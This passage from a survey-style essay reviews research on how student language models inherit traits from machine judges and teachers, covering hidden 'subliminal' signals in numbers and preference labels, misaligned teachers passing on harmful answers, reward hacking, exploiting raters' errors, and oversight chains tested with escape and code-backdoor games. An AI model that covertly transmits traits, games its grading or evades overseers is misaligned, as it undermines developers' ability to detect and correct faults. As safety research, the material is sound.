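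The work appeared in Nature in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Students based on GPT-4.1 mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Code and mathematical reasoning written by the teacher also passed on traits. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor language models told to look for the traits could reliably find them in the data.

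The effect depended on a shared base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. Traits also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. In simplified form, suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters and the teacher has since moved a small distance Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J records how the output responds to each parameter. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

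Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. A small step of imitation therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The same parameters produce number sequences and answers about animals, so training on one can change the other. If the two models started from different parameters, the guarantee disappears. The theorem also doesn't say which traits a student will pick up over many steps.

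*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to a direction in the model's activations. Telling the teacher model to love an animal shifts its activations in that direction, and training on the numbers it then generates gives the student a similar shift. Undoing the shift in trained students removed more than half of the behaviour. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

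Traits sometimes pass between models from different families. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models to compare students of teachers biased toward a particular animal with control students. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When one came from the Pythia family and the other from OLMo, 14 percent of students did so, with a median increase of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) reports that some hidden effects of ordinary preference data also persist across models with different architectures.

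Most of these traits are trivial, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to values in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained Llama models to side with one of two social groups on survey questions that divided people by party, education or religion. They then had these teachers answer questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. For every kind of teacher, task and student, the students of teachers with opposite leanings differed from each other in the same direction as their teachers did.

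All of these students except those in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* copied text. A preference label contains much less information.

### A biased judge ranks number sequences

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) tested whether preference labels alone can pass on a trait. The student and judge were separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student, which had no special trait, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge, which was instructed to love cats, lions or pandas, determined which ranked highest and lowest. The student then learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization.

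The researchers trained a second student on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a third on a neutral judge's labels. The table shows how much the first two students' preference for the judge's animal shifted relative to the third's, apparently in percentage points.

| Judge's animal | Judge's labels | Reversed labels | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
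| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The direction of the labels seems to have mattered, at least for cats and lions. Reversing the labels reduced the student's preference for cats, which would not have happened if practice at writing numbers were all that had increased it. For comparison, students that copied a biased teacher's numbers moved by 6.5 points for cats, 1.4 for lions and 4.6 for pandas. But the researchers appear to have trained only one student per condition, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gaps.

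In a second round, the trained students wrote new sequences for the judge to rank, then trained again. The traits strengthened only in students that imitated the top-ranked sequences, whose gaps started small and grew, for example from 2.3 to 3.7 points for lions. In students trained with direct preference optimization, the gap shrank from 13.3 to 8.2 points for cats, from 13.2 to 9.6 for lions and from 1.4 to 0.2 for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds.

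In these experiments, the researchers ranked the sequences by the judge's internal probabilities, after removing what a neutral judge would also have favoured, and never asked it for a verdict. In a further test, they asked the judge to choose between two sequences, which is closer to how developers collect labels. If the labels transmitted the judge's bias, a student trained on them should have preferred the animal more than one trained on the reversed labels did on most of the 50 test questions. It did so on none of the questions for cats, 12 percent for lions and 34 percent for pandas, so the effect was the opposite of what transmission would produce.

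Two judges acquired their preference through training, and one of them was also given the instruction. Their results were mixed, at 58 to 84 percent for lions and 62 to 70 percent for pandas but at most 2 percent for cats. The evidence that ordinary verdicts carry hidden traits is therefore weak so far.

### Hidden traits in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's traits pass to a student through unrelated material in a common form of reinforcement learning. The student writes eight attempts at each prompt, and the judge scores them. Training then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The students were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. Each student's judge was its own base model with a preference for one animal. The students wrote lists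 of invented words or of numbers, under rules that kept out the animals' names. The judge's score was the log-probability it gave each list, rather than an ordinary rating of quality.

Such training shifts a student's preferences for many reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started with the same weights and prompts, but one had a judge that preferred, say, sloths and the other had a judge that preferred lemurs. The researchers measured how far the two students' preferences moved apart. The movement the students shared varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as this difference, so comparing one student before and after training could easily mislead.

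The experiment had 48 conditions, combining two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two conditions were unusable because the starting student broke the writing rules too often. The other 46 had 8 to 28 pairs of runs each, and 17 of them showed the trait at a threshold where about one finding in 20 should be false. In all 17, the student moved in the judge's direction, and six of these conditions used only numbers. In the remaining 29, the effect may be absent or too small to detect.

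The effects were small. The ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7 percent between the paired students, so if one student was equally likely to name either animal, the other would pick its judge's favourite about 51.7 percent of the time. When Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in 12 conditions, choices between the animals moved by less than one percentage point, and none of the changes were statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

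A further experiment supports the idea that the judge's preference causes the transfer. When both students in a pair trained on the average of the two judges' scores, the transfer disappeared in both conditions tested, although the students still changed about as much overall.

### Why the same scores move one student and not another

Kim and Choi explain the effect with an approximation for the first training step:

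difference between the paired students ≈ η · Σ d(c) · k(c)

The sum runs over the lists c that the student writes. The term d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' scores for list c, with each judge's scores standardized within the group of eight. The term k(c) is how strongly making list c more likely would move the student towards the first judge's animal. Since d averages zero within each group, the sum is proportional to the covariance of d and k.

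In an invented example, four lists have d values of 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02, and the judge's scores are the same for three students. The first student has k values of 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the sum of d × k is 0.14 and the student moves towards the first judge's animal. The second has k values of 1, −2, −2 and 1, so the sum is zero and nothing is passed on. The third has the first student's k values with the opposite signs, so it moves away from the animal.

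The theory of label noise also covers this case. The judge's choices among number lists would look random to a person, but they are systematic for a student model whose parameters link those lists to the trait.

Kim and Choi identified some of what raised the scores. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the name of the animal in their instructions, and they slightly preferred larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Judges told to hate the animal kept most of these number preferences. In six conditions that the researchers retrained, the trait passed on in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate it, and in two when its instructions only mentioned it. Much of what reaches the student may therefore be an association with the animal's name rather than the judge's attitude towards the animal.

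The approximation becomes less accurate as training changes the student. For judges with an instructed preference, the correlation between d and k before training helped predict which animal pairs would show more transfer (r = 0.63 over 40 pairs), but it couldn't predict the result of a single run.

It also suggests why a judge from another model family has less influence. When Kim and Choi used Qwen judges for Llama students and the reverse, the scores still reflected the judge's animal in 45 of 46 conditions, but different lists scored highly. They detected no transfer in any condition. They also found none with judges of 8 billion parameters, even from the student's own family.

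### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions that a developer would not want. One judge in each pair favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and the other favoured polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment had 12 conditions with 40 pairs of runs each.

By the end of training, six conditions showed a reliable difference in how the students described their own manner, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The clearest difference was in a Qwen student that moved towards describing itself as harsh. When the researchers calculated which description a student would choose, the shifts were at most one percentage point, in both directions. These tests covered only what students said about themselves, so they don't show that any student became ruder to users.

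### Hidden traits beside visible biases

A judge that prefers harshness can pass it on much more directly than through unrelated material, by choosing the harsher answer in ordinary conversations. Visible preferences can change a student dramatically, as with the model that came to write 81 headings per answer, and they don't depend on a shared base model. For most developers, a judge's mistakes and its preference for length and flattery are probably more urgent than hidden traits in its labels.

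The laboratory effects are also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that a trait learned from a teacher's numbers weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, one method of fine-tuning, but they also found that it varied widely between training settings. After training on the same number sequences, one student named cats as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time and another did so 87 percent of the time.

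That range is also a reason not to dismiss the effect, because a small result in one experiment doesn't set a limit for others. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviour, including a tendency to hack in an agentic task, can pass through a teacher's text, though this also depended on the exact set-up. Nobody has yet shown that labels alone can transmit anything comparable. The label experiments used small models and mostly tested traits that the researchers had deliberately made strong.

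Hidden traits would matter most when a developer has removed the visible signs of a problem and assumes the remaining data are safe. The risk is probably greatest when the judge and the student share a base model, as they do when a model scores its own answers or ranks answers for its successor. Using a judge from another model family should reduce this risk, but that judge may still share the student's visible biases.

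Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge before training by measuring d and k on the student's own answers. Of the 12 conditions with dispositions, the three with the weakest match between d and k showed no transfer, and the other nine began to move in the predicted direction. But two of the nine later reversed, so a developer would still need to test the student after training. The check also works only for traits someone has thought to look for.

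## Whether students can improve on a judge's values

An answer key can show whether a student is better than its judge at mathematics, but there is no answer key for values. It also isn't obvious which of the judge's values the student would have to improve on. They could be the principles that a developer gives the judge, the priorities that the judge's verdicts show, or the views that the judge would endorse after careful reflection.

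### Three senses of a judge's values

Suppose a developer tells a judge to prefer honest answers, even unwelcome ones. The judge compares 100 pairs of answers to people who want an opinion on their business plans. In each pair, one answer points out a serious flaw and the other only encourages. The judge picks the honest answer 80 times. When the developer shows it the other 20 pairs and asks it to reconsider, it changes 15 verdicts. It keeps the other five, in which the person has just lost a parent and the plan can wait. The honest answer therefore wins 100 comparisons under the developer's principle, 80 under the judge's first verdicts and 95 under its considered view.

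A student can improve on a judge's verdicts by following the judge's principle more consistently. Suppose the judge prefers the honest answer in 80 of 100 comparisons. If the 20 exceptions look random to the student, it learns only that honest answers usually win. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of ln 4, or about 1.4 points. With β at 0.2, a student that was equally likely to write either answer before training writes the honest one 99.9 percent of the time afterward.

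The student therefore follows the principle in nearly all 100 cases, while the judge follows it in 80. The student also agrees with the judge's considered view more often than the judge does, in 95 cases compared with 85. But it is blunt with all five bereaved people, whom the judge treated gently. Optimization made the student more consistent in the same way that it multiplied section headings earlier. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the principle suits every case. If the judge's exceptions had followed a pattern, such as plans that mention religion, the student would probably have learned it too.

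A stronger claim would be that the student's values are better than those the judge would endorse on reflection. Testing this requires deciding whether the student or the judge is right about the bereaved people. A developer could ask a panel, let the panel deliberate first, or apply a moral theory. People disagree about which method to use, and the choice can determine whether the student counts as better than its judge. The same problem arose earlier in choosing between the standards of experts and ordinary users.

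Reflection is also an unstable standard. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and can find no fault in the reasoning. The report tentatively suggests considering all the other advertisements the person might have seen, since most versions of the person would reject the conclusion. A developer could similarly ask a judge to reconsider a verdict under many prompts. If the answers agree, the judge's view is stable, though it may still be wrong.

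### "What is good" and "what the judge approves"

Even if everyone agrees on the standard, a student may not learn it, because a different rule can fit the labels equally well. Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

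Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts what the system knows about the vault into an answer. A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, for instance if a thief has tampered with the camera. If the training labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them perfectly, and which one training produces depends on the kind of solution the training method tends to find. If people make systematic mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better.

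With a machine judge, the two rules are "choose the better answer" and "choose the answer the judge approves". A student with the same base model as its judge may learn the second rule especially easily, because it already has most of what it needs to predict the judge's verdicts.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related argument about human raters. Raters' errors, Yudkowsky writes, are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors. A system that learns this explanation and then looks for the highest ratings will seek out cases the raters get wrong.

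Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect values to fare worse than knowledge. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training can correct, but a goal that matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere produces no error to correct. Many different sets of goals can also be stable when an agent reflects on them.

This argument applies less strongly to what a student knows about people's values than to what it acts on, because a model that is wrong about people's values will predict human writing less well. The vault example is easier than most questions of value. Christiano and colleagues chose it partly because everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing.

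### What 50 errors cost

We can use bits to measure the advantage of the rule that includes the judge's errors. If an explanation gives a label probability p, the label takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so less probable labels take more bits. The Bradley-Terry training loss is the same quantity in different units.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs and gets 50 wrong. The explanation "the labels follow what is good, with a 5 percent chance of a random slip" pays

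950 × (−log₂ 0.95) + 50 × (−log₂ 0.05) ≈ 70 + 216 = 286 bits

The explanation "the labels follow what the judge approves" predicts every label, so it needs no extra bits to encode them. But it takes longer to state because it has to describe the judge's errors. It is the better explanation if that description takes fewer than 286 bits.

If all 50 errors concern one topic, the description only has to pick out that topic, which takes 20 bits if there are a million to choose from. The rule doesn't have to be perfect. If 60 pairs concern the topic and the judge is wrong on 50 of them, treating the topic as one with frequent errors adds 39 bits. If the errors have no pattern, the description has to list them. There are about 2²⁸² ways to choose 50 pairs out of 1,000, so the list takes about 282 bits.

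| Explanation of the 1,000 labels | Bits |
|---|---|
| What is good, with random slips | 286 |
| What is good, but always reversed on one topic | 20 |
| What is good, but usually reversed on one topic | 59 |
| What is good, plus a list of 50 exceptions | 282 |

The totals leave out the description of "what is good", which all four explanations share, and the few bits needed to state error rates or the number of exceptions. With those included, the list saves almost nothing. It also doesn't apply to new pairs, so there would be no reason to expect a student that memorized it to repeat the errors on them.

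With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the first explanation takes 2,864 bits and the list takes almost as many, but naming the topic still takes 20. This is the earlier argument that enough labels will outweigh any fixed starting preference, with the length of the judge's rule included.

A student can fit the judge's labels by learning "what is good, except on this topic", and it then inherits one fault. It can also fit them by learning to simulate the judge as a whole, but it would then repeat the judge's faults on topics that never came up in training too. Which of these it learns depends on what it already represents most simply.

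### Reasons a student might still learn the better rule

The student's earlier training may favour the better rule. Suppose that training has given it a simple representation of good answers, and modelling the judge would take 1,000 extra bits. Then 1,000 labels with 50 regular errors won't be enough to make the student model the judge, but 10,000 labels with the same error rate would. This is a reason to use a small number of careful labels to point the student towards a representation it already has.

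The error rate must then be very low. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 training examples, it can tolerate error rates well below one in 10,000. Machine preference labels are nowhere near that accurate. The report suggests several remedies:

- penalize an answer only when the labeller is confident that it is worse than an alternative;
- have an AI critic point out how the labeller might be mistaken;
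- find the few examples that most influence the result, then relabel or discard them.

Because such remedies exist, Christiano and colleagues consider labelling errors a smaller obstacle than the fact that both rules fit perfect labels. The first remedy would remove many close calls from a preference dataset, but it wouldn't help when the judge is confident in its biased judgements.

Limited capacity can also protect a student, as described earlier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that simulating the labeller may be simpler than translating everything the system knows into the labeller's concepts. Simulation requires only a model of how the labeller thinks, so it doesn't become harder as the system learns more, whereas translation does. This is another reason to doubt that limited capacity will protect a student much stronger than its judge.

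A third reply is that developers can write down the values they want. A student given the principle "prefer honest answers" could treat verdicts that contradict it as mistakes. But developers usually give the principle only to the judge, during labelling, and the student receives the resulting scores.

### Written principles and the verdicts made from them

*Constitutional AI*, which introduced this procedure, used 16 principles about harmlessness, many of them similar. For each of 182,831 comparisons, Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random and asked the judge which answer fitted it better. Under one principle, the better answer was the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Drawing from all 16 produced a more robust reward model than using a single principle, perhaps because any quirk in how the judge interpreted a principle affected fewer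 labels.

Crowdworkers then talked to the trained students, compared their answers, and rated students trained on the machine labels as more harmless than students trained on human labels. But the two sets of labels reflected different standards. The human labels came from an earlier project in which workers often rewarded evasive answers. In the new test, workers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were harmless, so the students trained on human labels were judged by a different standard from the one they had learned. The test also compared students only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a student's values were better than its judge's.

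Students trained for too long became overly harsh, or told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, its verdicts were close to 0 or 100 percent and the students became more extreme, so they also limited the judge's confidence. A range of 40 to 60 percent worked best. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 95 percent verdict corresponds to a lead of 2.9 points and a 60 percent verdict to 0.4, so the limit gave the student much smaller differences to exaggerate.

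In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked how detailed the principles need to be. They first trained a reward model with specific principles against five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. They then trained others with a single general idea, to do what is best for humanity, worded in nine ways. The judge and the largest reward models had 175 billion parameters.

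The general idea worked nearly as well as the specific principles for rejecting statements that expressed such traits. It was weakest on insistence on self-identity, where it led to the harmless choice only about 60 percent of the time. On 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on which was less harmful, a reward model trained with the general idea did better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

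A smaller student can pick up the obvious part of a judge's values and miss the rest, even when the judge's verdicts contain both. Kundu and colleagues trained reward models with 6.4 to 175 billion parameters on the same verdicts. The smaller models learned to recognize ordinary harmful answers fairly well, but most of the subtler traits required the largest model.

Kundu and colleagues warn that the general principle has "a potentially huge problem", because it leaves AI systems to interpret what is good for humanity. That interpretation presumably depends on the text a model learned from, and will vary with culture, language and era. A student that follows the principle more consistently than its judge is still following the judge's interpretation. Many of the tests also covered only what models say about themselves, and a model that no longer expresses a desire for power may not act more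 safely.

### Values from the student's own pretraining

Labels are only one source of a student's values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had such models score every possible one-word answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured versions of "Freedom".

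The new study used 54 versions of such questions. Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher than Llama-based models did, and ranked words about individual achievement and choice lower. On average, the ten top-scoring words for Gemma included five about relationships and none about achievement or choice. Llama's top ten included an average of 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or choice. The underlying language models differed in the same way before they became reward models.

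Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In tests with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even then, a Qwen-based model differed from both. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

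A likely explanation is that few preference pairs set freedom against love, so the labels hardly constrain how a reward model ranks them, and pretraining determines the ranking instead. Pretraining can affect the student in two ways, because in the formula for the trained student, the score r reflects the leanings of the reward model's base model and π₀ reflects those of the student's own.

A student may therefore differ from its judge in its priorities without improving on them. Few people would call either "love" or "freedom" the wrong answer, so the difference between the models is not an error that better labels would correct. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, though earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

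### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether a student can exceed a weaker model in properties other than accuracy. A 14-million-parameter model labelled data, and a 410-million-parameter student learned from the labels. The labels were ordinary classification labels, or generated text in the privacy test, rather than preferences. The researchers could add a term rewarding the property to either model's training loss. The table shows when the student did better than the weaker model.

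| Models trained with the extra term | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Adversarial changes | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelling model only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) report the same overall pattern in the published version of *Generalizing Trust*. Fairness and robustness improved when both models had the extra term, but privacy did not.

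In the fairness test, models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Unfairness was measured as the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. If more men than women in the data do, a perfectly accurate model is unfair by this measure. A student that filters out its judge's mistakes would then become more accurate without becoming fairer. This may be why fairer labels made the student fairer than before, but not fairer than the labelling model unless the student's own training also rewarded fairness. Many people would also dispute that fairness requires equal shares.

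Robustness means giving correct answers when the wording changes, so it unsurprisingly behaved more like accuracy. When only the labelling model had the extra term, the student was right on 75 percent of sentences in unfamiliar styles and the labelling model on 72 percent. Results were less reliable for adversarial changes, which are made deliberately to fool a model. With a labelling model of 70 million parameters, the student no longer did better, even when both models had the extra term.

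To test privacy, the researchers measured how much of the private email text in each model's training data an attacker could extract. The rate was 14 percent for the labelling model with privacy protection, 45 percent for an unprotected student and 26 percent for a protected one. Larger models tend to memorize more, and even the best large model trained on correct data did not beat the small one on privacy. Labels from a model that leaks little private text can't stop a student from leaking more, because privacy depends on how the student stores its own training data.

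### Direct tests on moral judgements

Few experiments have directly tested whether a student's moral judgements become better than its judge's. Burns and colleagues included ethics questions among their language datasets, but the recovery figures given earlier combine all the datasets. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) reports that strong students also outperformed weak supervisors in those three areas. Safety and toxicity are closer to values than mathematics is, but scoring the answers in both still requires a fixed standard.

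*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) tests moral judgement more directly, but without a separate judge. A model labelled moral questions itself, using a method that looks for mutually consistent labels, and then trained on those labels. On most tasks in ETHICS, a benchmark covering everyday morality, justice, duties and utilitarian reasoning, it matched a model trained on human labels. Llama 70B scored about 12 percentage points higher than Llama 8B, and utilitarian questions were the hardest.

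These results support the reply from prior knowledge, since the models evidently knew much of what the human labels would have taught them. They don't show that the models would keep this knowledge after training on thousands of verdicts from a judge with a consistent moral bias. To find out, researchers could give a judge a known bias, train one copy of a student on its labels and another on a human panel's, and compare both copies with the judge on new dilemmas. They would also need to record where panel members disagreed with each other, because a benchmark with one accepted answer per question can't show whether a student handles disputed questions better than its judge.

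## Chains of models that judge their successors

A student model that judges better than its own judge could label the training data for the next model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a scheme of this kind, called recursive reward modelling. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes it as a process in which reward models give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help to train increasingly capable systems.

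*Recursive oversight* means using models to help judge and train their successors. The hope is that nobody has to judge a model far more capable than they are. A person may be unable to check a long program written by such a model, but might be able to check one by a slightly more capable model if a trusted assistant pointed out the parts most likely to be wrong. Once the person trusts the new model too, it can help them check the next. Short chains exist today, since Claude ranks responses that Anthropic can use to train later versions of Claude.

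### When small steps beat one large one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each step as a game between an overseer and a more capable model that tries to get past it. They rate both players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's score is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step.

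Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and overseeing is easier than evading, which gives every overseer a 400-point head start. In a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9 percent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76 percent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33 percent of the time. With ten steps, the chain succeeds only 23 percent of the time because there are more chances to fail. Extra steps don't help without the head start, since one step succeeds 1 percent of the time and two steps succeed slightly less often.

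Engels and colleagues fitted their formulas to four games between language models. For a general gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 9.4 percent in a role-played escape attempt, 10.0 percent in finding backdoors in code, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia and 51.7 percent in debate. The debate figure is barely better than the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin.

Unlike an ordinary student, the opponents in these games were told to defeat the overseer. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues caution that real steps may depend on each other in ways that compound or reduce errors. The steps in a training chain are certainly dependent, because each judge has learned from the one before.

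### A simple equation for inherited error

Let b(t) be the systematic error of generation t, the percentage of cases on which it departs from the reference standard in a recurring way. Suppose that

b(t+1) = a · b(t) + c

where a is the share of the error that a judge passes on and c is the error that the new model adds, for instance from its own pretraining.

Suppose each model's error equals its judge's error multiplied by a, plus a new error c. If a is below 1, the error settles at c/(1 − a). With a = 0.6 and c = 2 percentage points, it settles at 5 points, because a model with an error of 5 points passes on 3 and its successor adds 2. If a is above 1, an existing error keeps growing even when no model adds a new one.

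| Generation | a = 0.6, c = 2, starting at 2 | a = 0.6, c = 2, starting at 20 | a = 1.1, c = 0, starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The chain in the last column looks like the best of the three for several generations. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor would probably miss the problem. The developer would need about 80,000 labelled cases from each generation to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 points with an ordinary significance test. Detecting the rise from 2.0 to 5.2 points takes roughly 500, so it helps to keep comparing new models with the first one.

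The numbers in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured a or c for frontier training, and a surely differs between kinds of error. One of Yue and Vance's student models exaggerated its judge's errors about former states but copied few of its errors about present-day ones. If we treat the judge's rejections and the student's refusals as the same error, a was about 1.1 for former states and 0.1 for present-day ones. Over many generations, the kinds of error with the highest a would dominate, however small they were at the start.

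### The goblins in ChatGPT

The equation also assumes that an error stays the same kind of error as it passes down the chain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread beyond where it started. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors and became even more common with GPT-5.4.

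OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's responses. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage this personality during training tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

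The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions. Yet as the creatures became more common in Nerdy samples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. They also returned through later training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers for supervised training, and GPT-5.5's data contained many goblins and gremlins, as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

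OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex. Removing a faulty reward evidently doesn't remove its effects on earlier models or on the text they have already written.

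OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from a model judge, so this may not be a case of a student inheriting a judge's preferences. A judge's preference could still spread in the same way. Most preferences are harder to spot than this one, because a slight lean towards flattery or one side of a moral question can't be found by searching for a single word like "goblin".

### Models that reward themselves

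The shortest chain is a model that judges its own answers and trains on the verdicts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. This model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one out of 5. They then trained it on its best and worst answers, using direct preference optimization, to produce a second model. They trained a third in the same way, using answers the second model had written and graded.

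| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Agreement with human rankings (%) | Answer length (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1.0 |
| Second | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1.4 |
| Third | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2.3 |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new human judgements, which is what recursive oversight requires. The win rates are less convincing because GPT-4 decided them and may have favoured the later models' longer answers. The researchers also preferred the later models in their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. Yuan and colleagues ran only three rounds, expected the improvement to level off, and left open whether the model might learn to exploit its own grading.

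The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a follow-up method called Meta-Rewarding. Its developers argued that a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and leads to reward hacking. They also had the model grade its own judgements, trained it on those grades, and added a correction for length. The same model still does all the grading, so it could easily miss the same things at every level.

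A version with simpler mathematics makes the risk easier to see. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. If we put this reward into the earlier formula for the trained student, with the current model as the starting point, we get

π(t+1) ∝ π(t)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that gives one of two possible answers 60 percent of the time gives it 69 percent of the time after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three. Because no outside information enters, the model becomes more consistent in giving the answer it already favoured, whether or not that answer is right.

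### Do traits grow from one generation to the next?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, come closest to measuring a chain of models that judge their successors. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or misanthropy, then trained each generation on its predecessor's output. They called a trait amplified if it rose at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth generation or later.

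Imitation rarely amplified a trait. When each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on documents its predecessor had written, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs and otherwise mostly persisted or faded. When the models imitated chat answers, growth was sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one case it disappeared when the researchers began with 26 examples of the trait instead of 24.

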